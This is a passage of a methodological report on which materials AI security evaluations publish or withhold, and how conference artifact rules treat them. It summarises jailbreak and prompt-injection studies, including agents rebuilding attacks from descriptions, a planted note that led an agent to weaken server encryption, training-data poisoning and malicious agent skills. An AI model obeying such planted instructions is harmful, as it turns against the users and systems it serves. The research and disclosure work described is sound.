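No published study appears to have tested whether attacks on language models can be reproduced from descriptions that omit the payloads. The closest design is from social science. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract descriptions of the methods in 48 papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced, with the numerical results removed. They then gave agents each description, the original data and blank results tables, but not the paper or its code.

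The agents did fairly well. For regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another, the best agent got the sign right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors (the usual 95% margin for statistical uncertainty) of the published values.

Many of the remaining errors came from gaps in the papers. For example, one paper didn't explain which value in its dataset identified Democrats, and agents that guessed differently got different answers. Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of discrepancies to papers that described their own code incompletely or incorrectly. That share is uncertain because a language model assigned the causes, and human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 labels they checked.

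The same agent could get different answers from the same description. When two of the agents repeated their work on 20 papers, the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in between 25% and 32% of the matched comparisons. A security team therefore learns more from giving its catalogue to three replicators than to one, because with only one it can't tell whether a poor match comes from the description or from an unlucky attempt.

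The social science results are probably too optimistic a guide to security tests, because Kohler and colleagues' agents had the original data. With that data, a correct program should produce almost exactly the published number. A team without the payloads has to create new attacks, and even a well-made attack may be stronger or weaker than the original.

In early versions of the study, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the researchers hid the numbers. To test the HERON catalogue in the same way, the original team could remove its success rates as well as its payloads, give the remaining description to several independent writers or agents, and run the emails they write through the original harness. Because the harness and the target would stay the same, any consistent gap between the old and new success rates would come from the attacks. The team could then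 find out what the descriptions of the entries with the largest gaps had left out.

### Public code often fails too

Replicators who get the code may still be unable to run it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, 12 of 31 safety benchmarks (39%) ran without modification. Another nine ran after changes, three didn't run within four hours of setup and debugging, and seven had no public code or only data and other materials. Eighteen of the 31 cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, and seven of those ran unmodified. The other 13 measure hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up).

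These figures are generous in some ways. Chu and colleagues had two doctoral researchers try each repository independently on a server with four powerful graphics processors, and used the better outcome. They counted a benchmark as runnable if its example scripts ran, which is much easier than reproducing the results in its paper. They covered papers only up to November 2024, though they found no significant improvement in runnability over the period they studied.

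When the update to OpenAI's library broke a benchmark, the two testers repaired it differently. One rewrote the affected calls according to OpenAI's migration guide, and the other added compatibility code or altered the library. Both approaches worked, but Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the repairs changed the scores.

Only 44% of 382 other papers on the same three topics had an accessible repository, so working from a written description is already common in LLM safety research, even when nobody has withheld the code for security reasons. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026), a related study on AI agents that check software vulnerabilities, found that only 10 of 18 tested research artifacts completed their stated workflow as released.

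Machine learning research in general has the same problem. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, along with whatever the authors had released. Before the test, they fixed one result per paper and decided how close an agent had to get. The best agent in each group reproduced:

- 41% of papers with public code, data and model weights
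- 27% of papers without the weights, where the agent had to train the model first
- 15% of papers without code

The three groups contain different papers, so the fall from 41% to 15% doesn't isolate the effect of missing code. Authors who release nothing may also write vaguer papers or use more complicated methods. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s comparison covers only five attacks, but it is more informative about this effect because it tests each one with and without code.

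Some of the failures were due more to the agents' weaknesses than to the papers. On average, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent's main error was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents used a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger systems might do better. But Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed that the necessary materials were available for the 41% group, and the best agent still failed on most of it. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) also identifies recovering an incompletely described workflow from a paper's text as a major bottleneck for agents.

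### The same description helps attackers

A replicator working from a written description needs a success rate close to the original, while an attacker using the same description needs only an attack that works often enough. Suppose the original HERON emails succeed 30% of the time, and emails written from the catalogue succeed 12% of the time. The 18-point gap makes this a poor reproduction, but 12% may be enough for an attacker who can send many emails.

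A description can be detailed enough for misuse even when it is too vague for scientific comparison. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s comparison of five attacks, agents without the code missed the published success rates by 10.5 percentage points on average. Their attacks still succeeded about two-thirds of the time, roughly 20 points less than when the code was supplied.

The rebuilt attacks also worked on models not tested in their original papers. The researchers ran all 30 against ten models with the same harness and judge, and 20 attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the models. Resistance varied widely, and against GPT-5.1 the average success rate was 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. Because GPT-4o was the judge, these rates may count some useless answers as successes.

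Withholding code also used to slow attackers down, because they had to understand the paper, write a program and fix its mistakes. With AI agents, much of that work now takes little effort. A delay of 28 minutes gives a developer almost no time to fix a flaw, and a person who couldn't have written the program may now be able to get one. The researchers acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier. The same automation also lets honest teams test new attacks soon after publication. But a team that withholds its code mainly to keep unskilled attackers away can expect less protection than it would have had a few years ago.

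It is less clear how much protection a team gets from withholding its payloads and templates, because *Jailbreak Foundry*'s agents often had the templates. Before deciding which details to publish, a team could estimate this by having agents write attacks from the draft catalogue. If the agents' emails succeed 28% of the time and the originals succeed 30%, the catalogue supports close replication, but withholding the original emails does little to stop someone from writing new ones. If the agents' emails succeed only 2% of the time, withholding the originals offers much more protection, but an outside team would probably learn little by repeating the test.

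## Deciding which materials to publish and which to withhold

A team that has had agents rebuild its attacks from the catalogue knows roughly how much protection withholding the payloads gives. It still has to decide whether to publish its other materials, such as the harness, the judge's prompt and the scores. These can also help attackers, but each item the team withholds makes some mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

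### Weighing help to attackers against help to checkers

Maple and colleagues distinguish information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. One way to make this precise is to assume that attackers take the cheapest route available. The saving from publishing an item is then

$$\text{saving} = c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{after}},$$

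where $c_{\text{before}}$ is the cost of the cheapest attack that public material already allows, and $c_{\text{after}}$ is the cost once the item is public too. Suppose a stranger could write a working HERON email from the catalogue in three hours, or copy one of the team's payloads in five minutes. Publishing the payload saves the attacker almost three hours. If an equally good email is already on a public website, publishing the payload saves nothing.

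The team then has to compare this saving with what the item would let outsiders check. It helps to name a specific error that a reader could find only with the item. With the payloads, for example, a second team could discover that its low success rate came from weak emails and not from a faulty harness. If the original team can't name such an error, even a small saving for attackers is a good reason to withhold the item.

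Items can also reveal more together than separately. A catalogue might give only the range of email lengths the team tried, while the results record gives the length and outcome of every email. Anyone who has both can work out the best length, which the team may have meant to keep private. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators to analyse what people could infer from the information they share. The team should therefore test the whole package as well as each item.

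The same saving can matter a great deal or very little, depending on the attack:

- *Severity* is how much harm a successful attack could do. Maple and colleagues judged their materials by the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. By that standard, a payload isn't safe to publish just because its goal in the test was harmless.
- *Transferability* is how well the attack works on other systems. A payload that works against one assistant with an unusual system prompt is less dangerous than one that works against most assistants.
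- *Scalability* is how cheaply an attacker can repeat the attack. Someone can send the same email to a million people, but can't hold a million hour-long conversations by hand.
- *Patchability* is whether anyone can fix the flaw for every user. A provider can update its own email filter, but it can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Release is also irreversible, while a team can still publish a file it has withheld. This favours waiting when the team is unsure, though people may rely on a mistaken result in the meantime.

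Maple and colleagues also considered whether the material had a lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers lacked information or physical resources. More instructions would be little help to an attacker who already knows the method but can't get the equipment.

### Applying the test to each item

The table applies this test to the main materials a security evaluation produces. The last column gives defaults, which a team should change if its attacks are unusually dangerous or already widely available.

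| Material | What it could save an attacker | What outsiders could check with it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Usually little, unless it identifies an unfixed flaw or a route to a dangerous weapon | Whether two tests measure the same thing | Publish, with a summary in place of any sensitive detail |
| Attack catalogue | Some of the work of choosing a method | Which attacks the team tried and how often | Publish mechanisms and counts, but withhold the most effective settings |
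| Harness code | Little if it only delivers attacks and records results, but a lot if it also writes payloads | Whether attacks reached the system and how the harness counted errors | Publish the delivery code and withhold the payload generator |
| Judge prompt | Little directly, though developers could tune their systems to it | Why the judge makes mistakes | Publish for a one-off study. For a continuing benchmark, publish the rubric and error rates now and the prompt when the judge is retired |
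| Seed prompts | Usually little, because they are plain requests, but some contain hazardous details | Whether the requests are really harmful and how difficult they are | Publish a representative sample, with hazardous details removed |
| Payloads | Often most of the work | Whether two results differ because one team wrote stronger attacks | Withhold if they would save attackers much work, or while a benchmark still uses them |
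| Transcripts | The payload and, in a jailbreak, the harmful answer | Whether the judge's verdicts are correct | Withhold the text and publish the coded results record |
| Per-system scores | The search for a weak target | Which systems are more resistant, and by how much | Publish overall scores with margins of error, and consider finer breakdowns separately |

Some rows need two decisions because one name covers materials with different risks. For example, "harness code" can include a program that puts a supplied email in a test mailbox, which helps others check results and is of little use to criminals. It can also include a program that writes new emails until one succeeds, which is an attack tool. If both are in the same repository, the team should separate them before deciding that the harness code is too dangerous to publish.

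### How MLCommons built and scored its benchmark

The need to keep payloads private affected which systems the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 could test. Maple and colleagues used open-weight models partly to control who kept copies of the prompts. They selected eight, mainly by recent downloads, with at most one from each developer in each of two size classes, and tested them against single-prompt jailbreaks. The smaller class, which they call "Accessible", contained Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger class contained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

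The harmful requests came from AILuminate, MLCommons' ordinary safety benchmark, which has a public practice set and a private official set. The team started with about 12,000 practice prompts and kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models. It ranked these by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75 for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Two people then chose 24 prompts per hazard, preferring short, clear requests that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks. This gave 264 seed prompts that most models handled safely but some didn't, which left room for the jailbreaks to increase the number of unsafe responses.

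Each model received the seeds unaltered and then as jailbreaks. A judge built from language models rated every response from 0 to 2 on *legitimization*, how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement*, how much practical help it gives. For nine of the hazards, a response was considered unsafe if it scored 2 on either scale. For privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counted.

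The main measure is the *resilience gap*,

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}},$$

where $NVR$ is the share of responses that don't violate the safety standard. Across the eleven attacks with reported results, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap was

$$(100 - 11.08) - (100 - 18.65) = 7.57 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The jailbreaks had the largest effect on requests that models usually refuse. Unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Role-play attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and wrappers 32.8%, while encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation each produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

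The average gap also hides large differences between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, but three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of their answers. Readers can't tell from the published results which of these explanations apply. Someone with the transcripts could at least look for refusals, confused answers and encoded text.

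### What MLCommons published and withheld

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy and the selection procedure | The attacks' identities, the attacked prompts, the record of which attack went with which seed, and the code |
| Judge | The stages, rubric, rules for deciding that a response is unsafe, and measured error rates | The component models, their prompts, decoding procedures, thresholds and the method of combining their verdicts |
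| Results | Overall grades and resilience gaps for each model, and pooled results by hazard and by attack category | Each model's results by hazard or attack category |

ISED says that evaluators should disclose a judge model's version and prompt because readers need them to interpret the scores. But Maple and colleagues withhold both so that developers can't tune a model to satisfy the judge. ISED's advice seems right for a single study, where a later model tuned to the judge can't affect the published result. Evaluators have more reason to keep the judge private when their benchmark will score future models.

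Outsiders can learn a lot from the judge's two published error rates. The judge flagged 37.9% of the responses that humans labelled safe and missed 16.4% of those they labelled unsafe. If these rates held across the whole benchmark, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses, however many were safe. But it flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without an attack, so its false-alarm rate must be much lower on the benchmark as a whole than on the 859 human-labelled responses. Perhaps the labelled set contained fewer easy refusals, but outsiders can't confirm this without the withheld labels and responses.

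Maple and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the unsafe-response rates as precise estimates. They expect the grades to be more reliable, because each grade depends on a model's unsafe rate divided by that of a fixed reference model, and the same judge scored both. But dividing doesn't cancel out the judge's false alarms. If the reference model's true rate is 5% and another model's is 15%, the ratio is 3 and the second model's grade should be "Poor". If the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones for both models, the measured rates are 14% and 22%. The ratio falls to about 1.6, which raises the grade to "Fair".

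### Why scores for each model and hazard stayed private

A member organisation of MLCommons argued that results as sensitive as a named model's score on a particular hazard must be accurate. Maple and colleagues agreed and will publish such scores only with margins of error, which version 1.0 couldn't adequately produce. Because its judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a margin of error would have accounted for uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not for the judge's mistakes.

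The samples were also small. With 24 seeds, one response changes a model's baseline rate for a hazard by more than 4 percentage points. If the true rate is 20%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 16 points in either direction. Attacking each seed in several ways gives more responses, but they all come from the same 24 requests. Some pooled figures are also based on few responses, such as the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes, which represents three responses out of 192.

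A ranking based on so few responses could unfairly damage a developer's reputation or falsely reassure customers of a model that did well by chance. If the ranking were correct, it would show attackers which model is weakest. Better measurement would make the ranking more accurate but would not stop attackers from using it, so a team needs to consider misuse again once its margins of error are small.

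Maple and colleagues expect to reach different decisions for two very severe hazards. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all models, because specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles to an attack. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish scores for each model in future releases, because child-safety experts told them the scores would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The team therefore has to consider who would use the information and what they could do with it, as well as how severe the hazard is.

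### When a threat model is sensitive

The table of defaults recommends publishing most threat models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is more cautious about tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. The Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, proposes three reporting tiers.

| Tier | Audience | Examples of contents |
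|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results |
| 3 | The model's developer and others responsible for safeguards | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

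The Forum places fully specified threat models in the restricted second tier. For the most severe threats, it recommends keeping these models mostly private even within trusted networks. Withholding the payloads may therefore not be enough to make everything else safe to publish.

The difference comes largely from what the two fields put in a threat model. In the HERON threat model, a stranger may send ten emails and doesn't know the system prompt. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from reading this. A complete biological threat model might include an organism, the hardest step in producing it, and the help that would get someone past that step. This information could be useful to a malicious person who never uses the AI system.

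But a security team can't assume that its own threat model is safe to publish. If the HERON specification said that the filter skips messages above a certain length, every reader would know how to get past it. The seed requests in a jailbreak test can also contain the kind of biological detail that worries the Forum.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, offers a workable compromise. Its minimum public description of a threat model covers the type of attacker, the kind of misuse, and the AI abilities that would make it possible. The example it gives describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training, and names an official category of dangerous agents but no particular organism. The developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, which then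 provides a statement for the report.

A jailbreak team could similarly publish the attacker's access, budget and feedback rule in full, but describe a weapons-related goal only by category. A second team would then have to choose its own requests within that category, and might choose ones that models refuse more readily. The original team can reduce this problem by publishing a redacted example with a note on how typical it is. McCaslin and colleagues do this for one question, replacing its hazardous parts with the label "REDACTED" and noting that its difficulty is at the 54th percentile of the test.

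The Frontier Model Forum also lets several publication decisions depend on the results. A developer might normally name the model it tested but leave out the name after finding a dangerous weakness. It might publish extensive evidence that a model lacks an ability but very little if the model turns out to have it. This is sensible for a single report, but over many reports the public would see far more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones. An unexplained omission could also suggest that the developer found something dangerous. Developers could reduce both problems by deciding before the test what they will publish for each possible result and stating that rule in every report.

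### Omissions that have nothing to do with security

ISED recommends transparency as the default. It asks evaluators to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. For public reports on jailbreaks, however, it tells them to withhold every feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could assist malicious actors. Taken literally, that instruction would cover nearly everything, because even a list of an assistant's tools could help an attacker a little. A narrower rule would weigh how much effort the material would save an attacker against how much it would help others check the results.

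Many reports leave out information that this narrower rule would allow them to publish. STREAM has 28 criteria, which its developers refined with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It assesses only how well a report explains its tests, so a clear report about a bad test can still score highly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to compare reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

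Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. A single test usually met far fewer criteria than the best practices of the three reports combined. The best-documented o3 test met 11 of 20 criteria, including partial credit, while no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

Some of the missing information was already public. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of one test. Still, including these scores would have saved an attacker no work, and it would have given readers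 a very different picture of the model.

The criteria that no report met included example questions, full details of how the testers got the best performance from the model, and a statement of what results would have disproved the report's conclusions. A developer can redact an example question. Publishing the techniques for improving performance is more contentious, and the Frontier Model Forum puts them in its second tier, although it notes that many experts want them public. A statement of what would disprove a conclusion has no obvious use to an attacker, so security is a weak reason to leave it out.

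All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most tests independently and by inviting the companies to object. The companies published their reports before STREAM came out, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose without it, not whether they complied with it.

### The argument for publishing payloads

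Some researchers release their payloads because they think secrecy would protect almost nobody. In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) tested whether AI agents would weaken a server's encryption settings after reading a note that presented the change as ordinary engineering advice. One model did so in all 40 trials with the note and in none of 40 trials with a neutral document. It refused when the request openly stated its purpose.

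Han argues that withholding the note would prevent independent verification and do little to hinder the attack, because an attacker could easily write a similar one. The experiment's result does depend unusually heavily on the exact text. Readers can't judge whether the note looks like ordinary advice, or whether the neutral document is a fair comparison, without seeing both.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also describes its method for planting hidden preferences in a model through the training data, prints samples of the poisoned data and provides the code. These details make it easier for outsiders to check the paper's report that this attack survived all 11 data-level defences the researchers tried.

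Han's argument is strong when an attack is easy to rebuild, but the researchers who designed it may underestimate how hard that would be for others. They can check by having agents rebuild it from the public description. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, agents took about half an hour per jailbreak on average, which suggests that they will often succeed when the description includes the templates. Saving attackers even a little time can still matter if thousands of unskilled people would use the attack once someone handed it to them, so the team also has to consider scalability.

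Delayed release can help when the flaw is fixable. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) tested prompt injection against AI agents in live software-development systems. The researchers reported every confirmed vulnerability to the affected providers, waited for the agreed disclosure period to end, and published the payloads for all eleven attack scenarios. This gave providers time to respond and lets outsiders examine exactly what the researchers ran.

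A disclosure period can end without a fix, however. Isbarov and colleagues say that any of their results may have changed in response to the disclosures, and that someone would have to rerun the tests to find out. A team with a severe attack could withhold the payloads until a retest shows the attack no longer works, but then a provider could keep them secret indefinitely by not fixing the vulnerability. A fixed deadline prevents this but risks exposing users. The Frontier Model Forum allows wider sharing of a vulnerability either after a fix or after a preset period, and gives 12 months as an example.

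### Keeping some items back so the test stays useful

The arguments for full release mostly concern misuse and leave out contamination, which can ruin a benchmark even if every payload in it is harmless. According to Maple and colleagues, BenchRisk, a study of benchmark reliability, found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. Benchmarks can also lose their value because every model learns to do well at the task, so this finding doesn't show how much longer secrecy would keep them useful. But it suggests that a team that publishes its entire test set shouldn't expect the scores to mean the same thing for years.

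These concerns apply to different kinds of research. Han's experiment with agents recorded whether particular models made a particular change, and that result remains true even if a developer later trains a model to ignore the published note. A benchmark is supposed to measure future models, so training them on its payloads undermines its purpose. Even Han withheld the answer keys to a test of human annotators so that future annotators could take it without having seen the answers.

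ISED proposes publishing only part of a test set, and warns that the private part has to be large because developers can use the public items to generate similar training data. The private items can also help detect contamination. Suppose the email team randomly divides its thousand emails into two equal sets and publishes one. At first, emails from both sets succeed 30% of the time. If, a year later, the public emails succeed 5% of the time and the private ones 25%, the developer has probably tuned the assistant to the public set. Without the private set, readers might have thought the assistant had become much more secure.

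A team worried about misuse could publish its weaker payloads instead of a random half, as in the competition that Abdelnabi and colleagues contrast with their own. Outsiders can use such a set to try out a harness, but not to estimate how the system would do against the strongest attacks. It is also less useful for detecting contamination, because the private attacks would succeed more often even if no developer had seen the public ones. The team would need to publish both sets' original success rates so that readers could tell whether the gap had grown.

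Teams can also replace test items as they become less useful. Maple and colleagues point to JBDistill, which regenerates its prompts, and SORRY-Bench, which restricts access to its dataset and issues new versions. A team that replaces its emails every year could publish the retired ones if they no longer pose a serious misuse risk. Outsiders could then check last year's results while this year's emails stayed private.

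The email team could record these decisions beside each withheld item. For the 312 MAIL-02 emails, the entry might read: "Withheld because they still work against current assistants and remain in the test. We will review them in 12 months, or sooner if the provider fixes the flaw and we replace the emails." The team might withhold the best parameter settings only because they still work, so it could release them after a fix even if the emails stayed in the test.

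## What publication venues require when artifacts are withheld

If the email team wants to publish at a major security conference, it has to follow the conference's rules on artifacts such as code, data and payloads. These rules generally allow teams to withhold dangerous material, but they differ on who has to accept the reasons for withholding it and whether anyone outside the team checks it.

### Artifact evaluation and its badges

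In *artifact evaluation*, a committee examines a paper's artifacts, usually after other reviewers have accepted the paper, and awards badges that appear with it. IEEE S&P, a security symposium run by the engineering society IEEE, defines three badges:

- *Available* means that anyone can retrieve the artifact from a permanent public archive.
- *Functional* means that the artifact has adequate documentation, includes the key components the paper describes, and runs on machines other than the authors' own.
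- *Reproduced* means that the committee used the artifact to get results that support the paper's main claims, within an allowed tolerance.

The third badge corresponds to reproducibility in ACM's sense, because the evaluators use the authors' own materials. It is weak evidence that a second team would get the same result with its own payloads, and it doesn't guarantee that the test measures the right thing. A harness that failed to deliver most of its payloads, like the one Shaw audited, could produce the published number every time.

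IEEE S&P doesn't say how large the tolerance should be, so authors should propose one. If the email team states that its attack success rate should fall between 25% and 35%, the evaluators will know what counts as a failure.

### The USENIX Security 2026 rules

USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, made one part of artifact evaluation compulsory for its 2026 security symposium. The process starts at submission. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* requires an "Open Science" appendix that lists every artifact reviewers need to evaluate the paper and explains how to get it. Authors must share the artifacts at the same time, through links that don't reveal their names.

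Authors who leave something out must explain why in the appendix. The call's examples of acceptable reasons are licensing restrictions, the protection of study subjects, and the wish "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". USENIX's separate call for artifacts adds nondisclosure agreements and ethical concerns, and mentions interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet).

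The paper's reviewers then judge the reasons. If they don't accept them, the authors must submit the artifacts or the paper won't be published. This could be difficult for the email team if it had promised a provider to keep the emails secret until a fix was ready. The team also can't wait to decide until it knows whether the paper is good enough. In the second of the year's two cycles, papers were due on 5 February 2026, and authors heard the result on 14 May.

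Withholding artifacts until defences are in place is a temporary measure. It suits a team waiting for a provider to update a filter, but not attacks on open-weight models, since no defence will reach every copy. None of the example reasons covers contamination, but they are only examples. A team could still argue that publishing its emails would ruin the benchmark, though it would need to persuade the reviewers. A team worried about both misuse and contamination should state both reasons.

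A good reason for withholding one artifact doesn't justify withholding the others. After conditional acceptance, the evaluation committee checks that everything the authors promised to release is public, permanent and the same as what they submitted. The files have to be in an archive such as Zenodo or FigShare. GitHub repositories and personal websites don't qualify because their owners can change or delete the files.

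For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommends a *restricted deposit*, in which the archive stores the files permanently but the authors decide who may download them. The email team would make an open deposit of the threat model, catalogue, delivery code, judge and coded results, and a restricted deposit of the thousand emails and their transcripts. USENIX would rescind the paper's acceptance if the team also restricted the delivery code, even after the evaluation had finished.

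Under these rules, a paper can carry the "Artifacts Available" badge while its payloads stay private. According to USENIX's *Submission instructions*, the committee checks the artifacts that the authors promised in the Open Science appendix. Readers can easily misunderstand the badge unless they check the appendix to see which artifacts it covers.

### Private artifacts can still earn badges

USENIX explicitly allows authors who withhold their payloads to apply for both the functional and reproduced badges. At least two committee members review each submission. They must keep the artifact confidential during and after the evaluation, and they may not retain any part of it.

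This lets two people with no stake in the paper run the email team's private emails through the harness and see whether about 30% of them work, which readers of the public files can't do. The emails can stay under the team's control, because USENIX lets authors start the evaluation on internet-accessible machines that they own or lease. Authors must flag any attack that is destructive by design, such as one that makes an agent delete files, so that the evaluators can take precautions.

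The submission instructions also require permanent storage of the final artifacts for these badges. A restricted deposit would probably satisfy both requirements, but USENIX doesn't say so directly, so a team should ask the committee's chairs before relying on one.

The badge also leaves some doubts about a private test. The evaluators work with whatever the authors give them, and may not notice if they left out a batch of emails that failed. Readers learn that the check succeeded, but can't see the transcripts that convinced the evaluators. They can at least see which claims the evaluators were supposed to test, because USENIX requires an *artifact appendix* that lists the paper's major claims and explains how to reproduce each one. USENIX intends to publish this appendix alongside the artifact.

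### How other venues differ

ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers* is fairly similar to USENIX's, while IEEE S&P makes artifact evaluation optional. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this checklist and its guidelines at the end of the paper.

| Venue | Do authors have to share artifacts? | What happens if they withhold some? | Can a committee check artifacts that will stay private? |
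|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, at submission | Reviewers must accept the reasons, or the authors lose the paper | Yes |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Yes, if the main contributions depend on them | Reviewers may reject a paper if they can't evaluate a central claim and the reasons are unconvincing | Paper reviewers can examine them in confidence |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | No, but the organisers strongly encourage it | The paper may go without badges | No, although authors may delay release |
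| NeurIPS checklist | Not usually | Authors explain their answer | The checklist doesn't provide for this |

ACM CCS accepts responsible disclosure concerns and "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely" as reasons for withholding artifacts. It encourages authors to give reviewers partial, synthetic or redacted versions. The email team could offer its sanitised examples and a few emails that no longer work. After acceptance, CCS only encourages authors to move their artifacts to a permanent archive, whereas USENIX requires it.

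CCS also forbids reviewers from uploading any part of a submission to a public AI service, and treats the listed artifacts as part of the submission. On a strict reading, a reviewer couldn't paste a payload into a commercial chatbot to check it. Authors could make checking easier by including results on an open-weight model that the reviewer can run locally. A separate committee offers optional evaluation of accepted papers. ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* for the previous year's conference promised confidentiality and accepted artifacts that weren't public.

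The IEEE S&P rule matters most for benchmarks. The organisers will evaluate an exploit under embargo, but they expect everything in the evaluation to become public eventually and refuse proprietary artifacts that never will. A team can have its emails evaluated if it plans to publish them after a fix. If it wants to keep them private indefinitely to prevent contamination, it would probably have to submit only its public harness, or commit to releasing the emails when it retires the test.

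The NeurIPS checklist covers openness and safety in separate items. Item 5 covers whether the paper provides open access to data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. "No" is an acceptable answer, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Item 11 covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as usage guidelines or access restrictions. A paper must still offer a reasonable way to reproduce or verify its results, but detailed instructions or access to a hosted model can be enough.

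### Changes for 2027

USENIX softened the wording of its rules for the 2027 symposium in its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), dated 7 July. It now "encourages" authors to release artifacts as far as confidentiality allows, and it makes acceptance conditional on public release only for submitted artifacts that can be public. Authors must still include an Open Science appendix. They get three extra days after the paper deadline to upload their files, as they did in the second cycle of CCS 2026.

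USENIX now asks authors to show the paper's reviewers even the artifacts they won't publish, if at all possible, and to mark those artifacts as private in the appendix. Danger to the public is no longer much of a reason to withhold payloads from reviewers, because reviewers must keep them confidential. USENIX gives nondisclosure agreements and legal constraints as examples of reasons not to submit an artifact at all.

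USENIX also shortened its attack-related reason for withholding artifacts to "adversarial risk", with no mention of defences. This should make it easier to justify withholding attacks on open-weight models, but it removes the hint that authors should release the material once a defence exists. The examples still don't include contamination.

USENIX invited replication papers in 2026 but won't accept them in 2027. A team that rebuilt someone else's private test from the public description would have to find another venue or present the work as a new study. IEEE S&P has kept its position on artifacts that will never be public.

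### Public labels and private malware samples

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) follows the USENIX rules in a study of *agent skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend a coding agent. Skills run with the user's full privileges. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries, flagged 4,287 by pattern matching, and ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. They confirmed 157 as malicious and identified 632 vulnerabilities in them.

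According to their Open Science appendix, the labels, detection software and analysis scripts are public, with a permanent copy on Zenodo. The malicious skills are available only on request, under stated conditions, so that the archive doesn't become a source of malware. The researchers don't distribute the original collection or the other flagged skills, and tell readers to run the software on the current registries instead.

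The abstract describes the dataset as publicly available, and the introduction describes "all artifacts" the same way, so someone who read only those sections wouldn't learn that the samples are restricted. The email team could avoid this by writing in its abstract, "The harness and coded results are public, and the emails are available on request."

Readers can check much of the statistical analysis without seeing any malware. For example, the paper reports a link between stealing credentials and sending data to an outside server. Of the 157 skills, 58 did both, 43 only stole credentials, 21 only sent data and 35 did neither. The odds ratio is

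$$\frac{58 \times 35}{43 \times 21} \approx 2.25,$$

which is close to the published 2.24. But the paper interprets this as meaning that skills that steal credentials are 2.2 times more likely to send data out. The counts show that 57% of them do, compared with 38% of the others, so they are only about 1.5 times as likely. The paper also says that the result, with a p-value of 0.020, survives a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. That is true only if the researchers count at most two comparisons, and the paper mentions 91 pairs of patterns.

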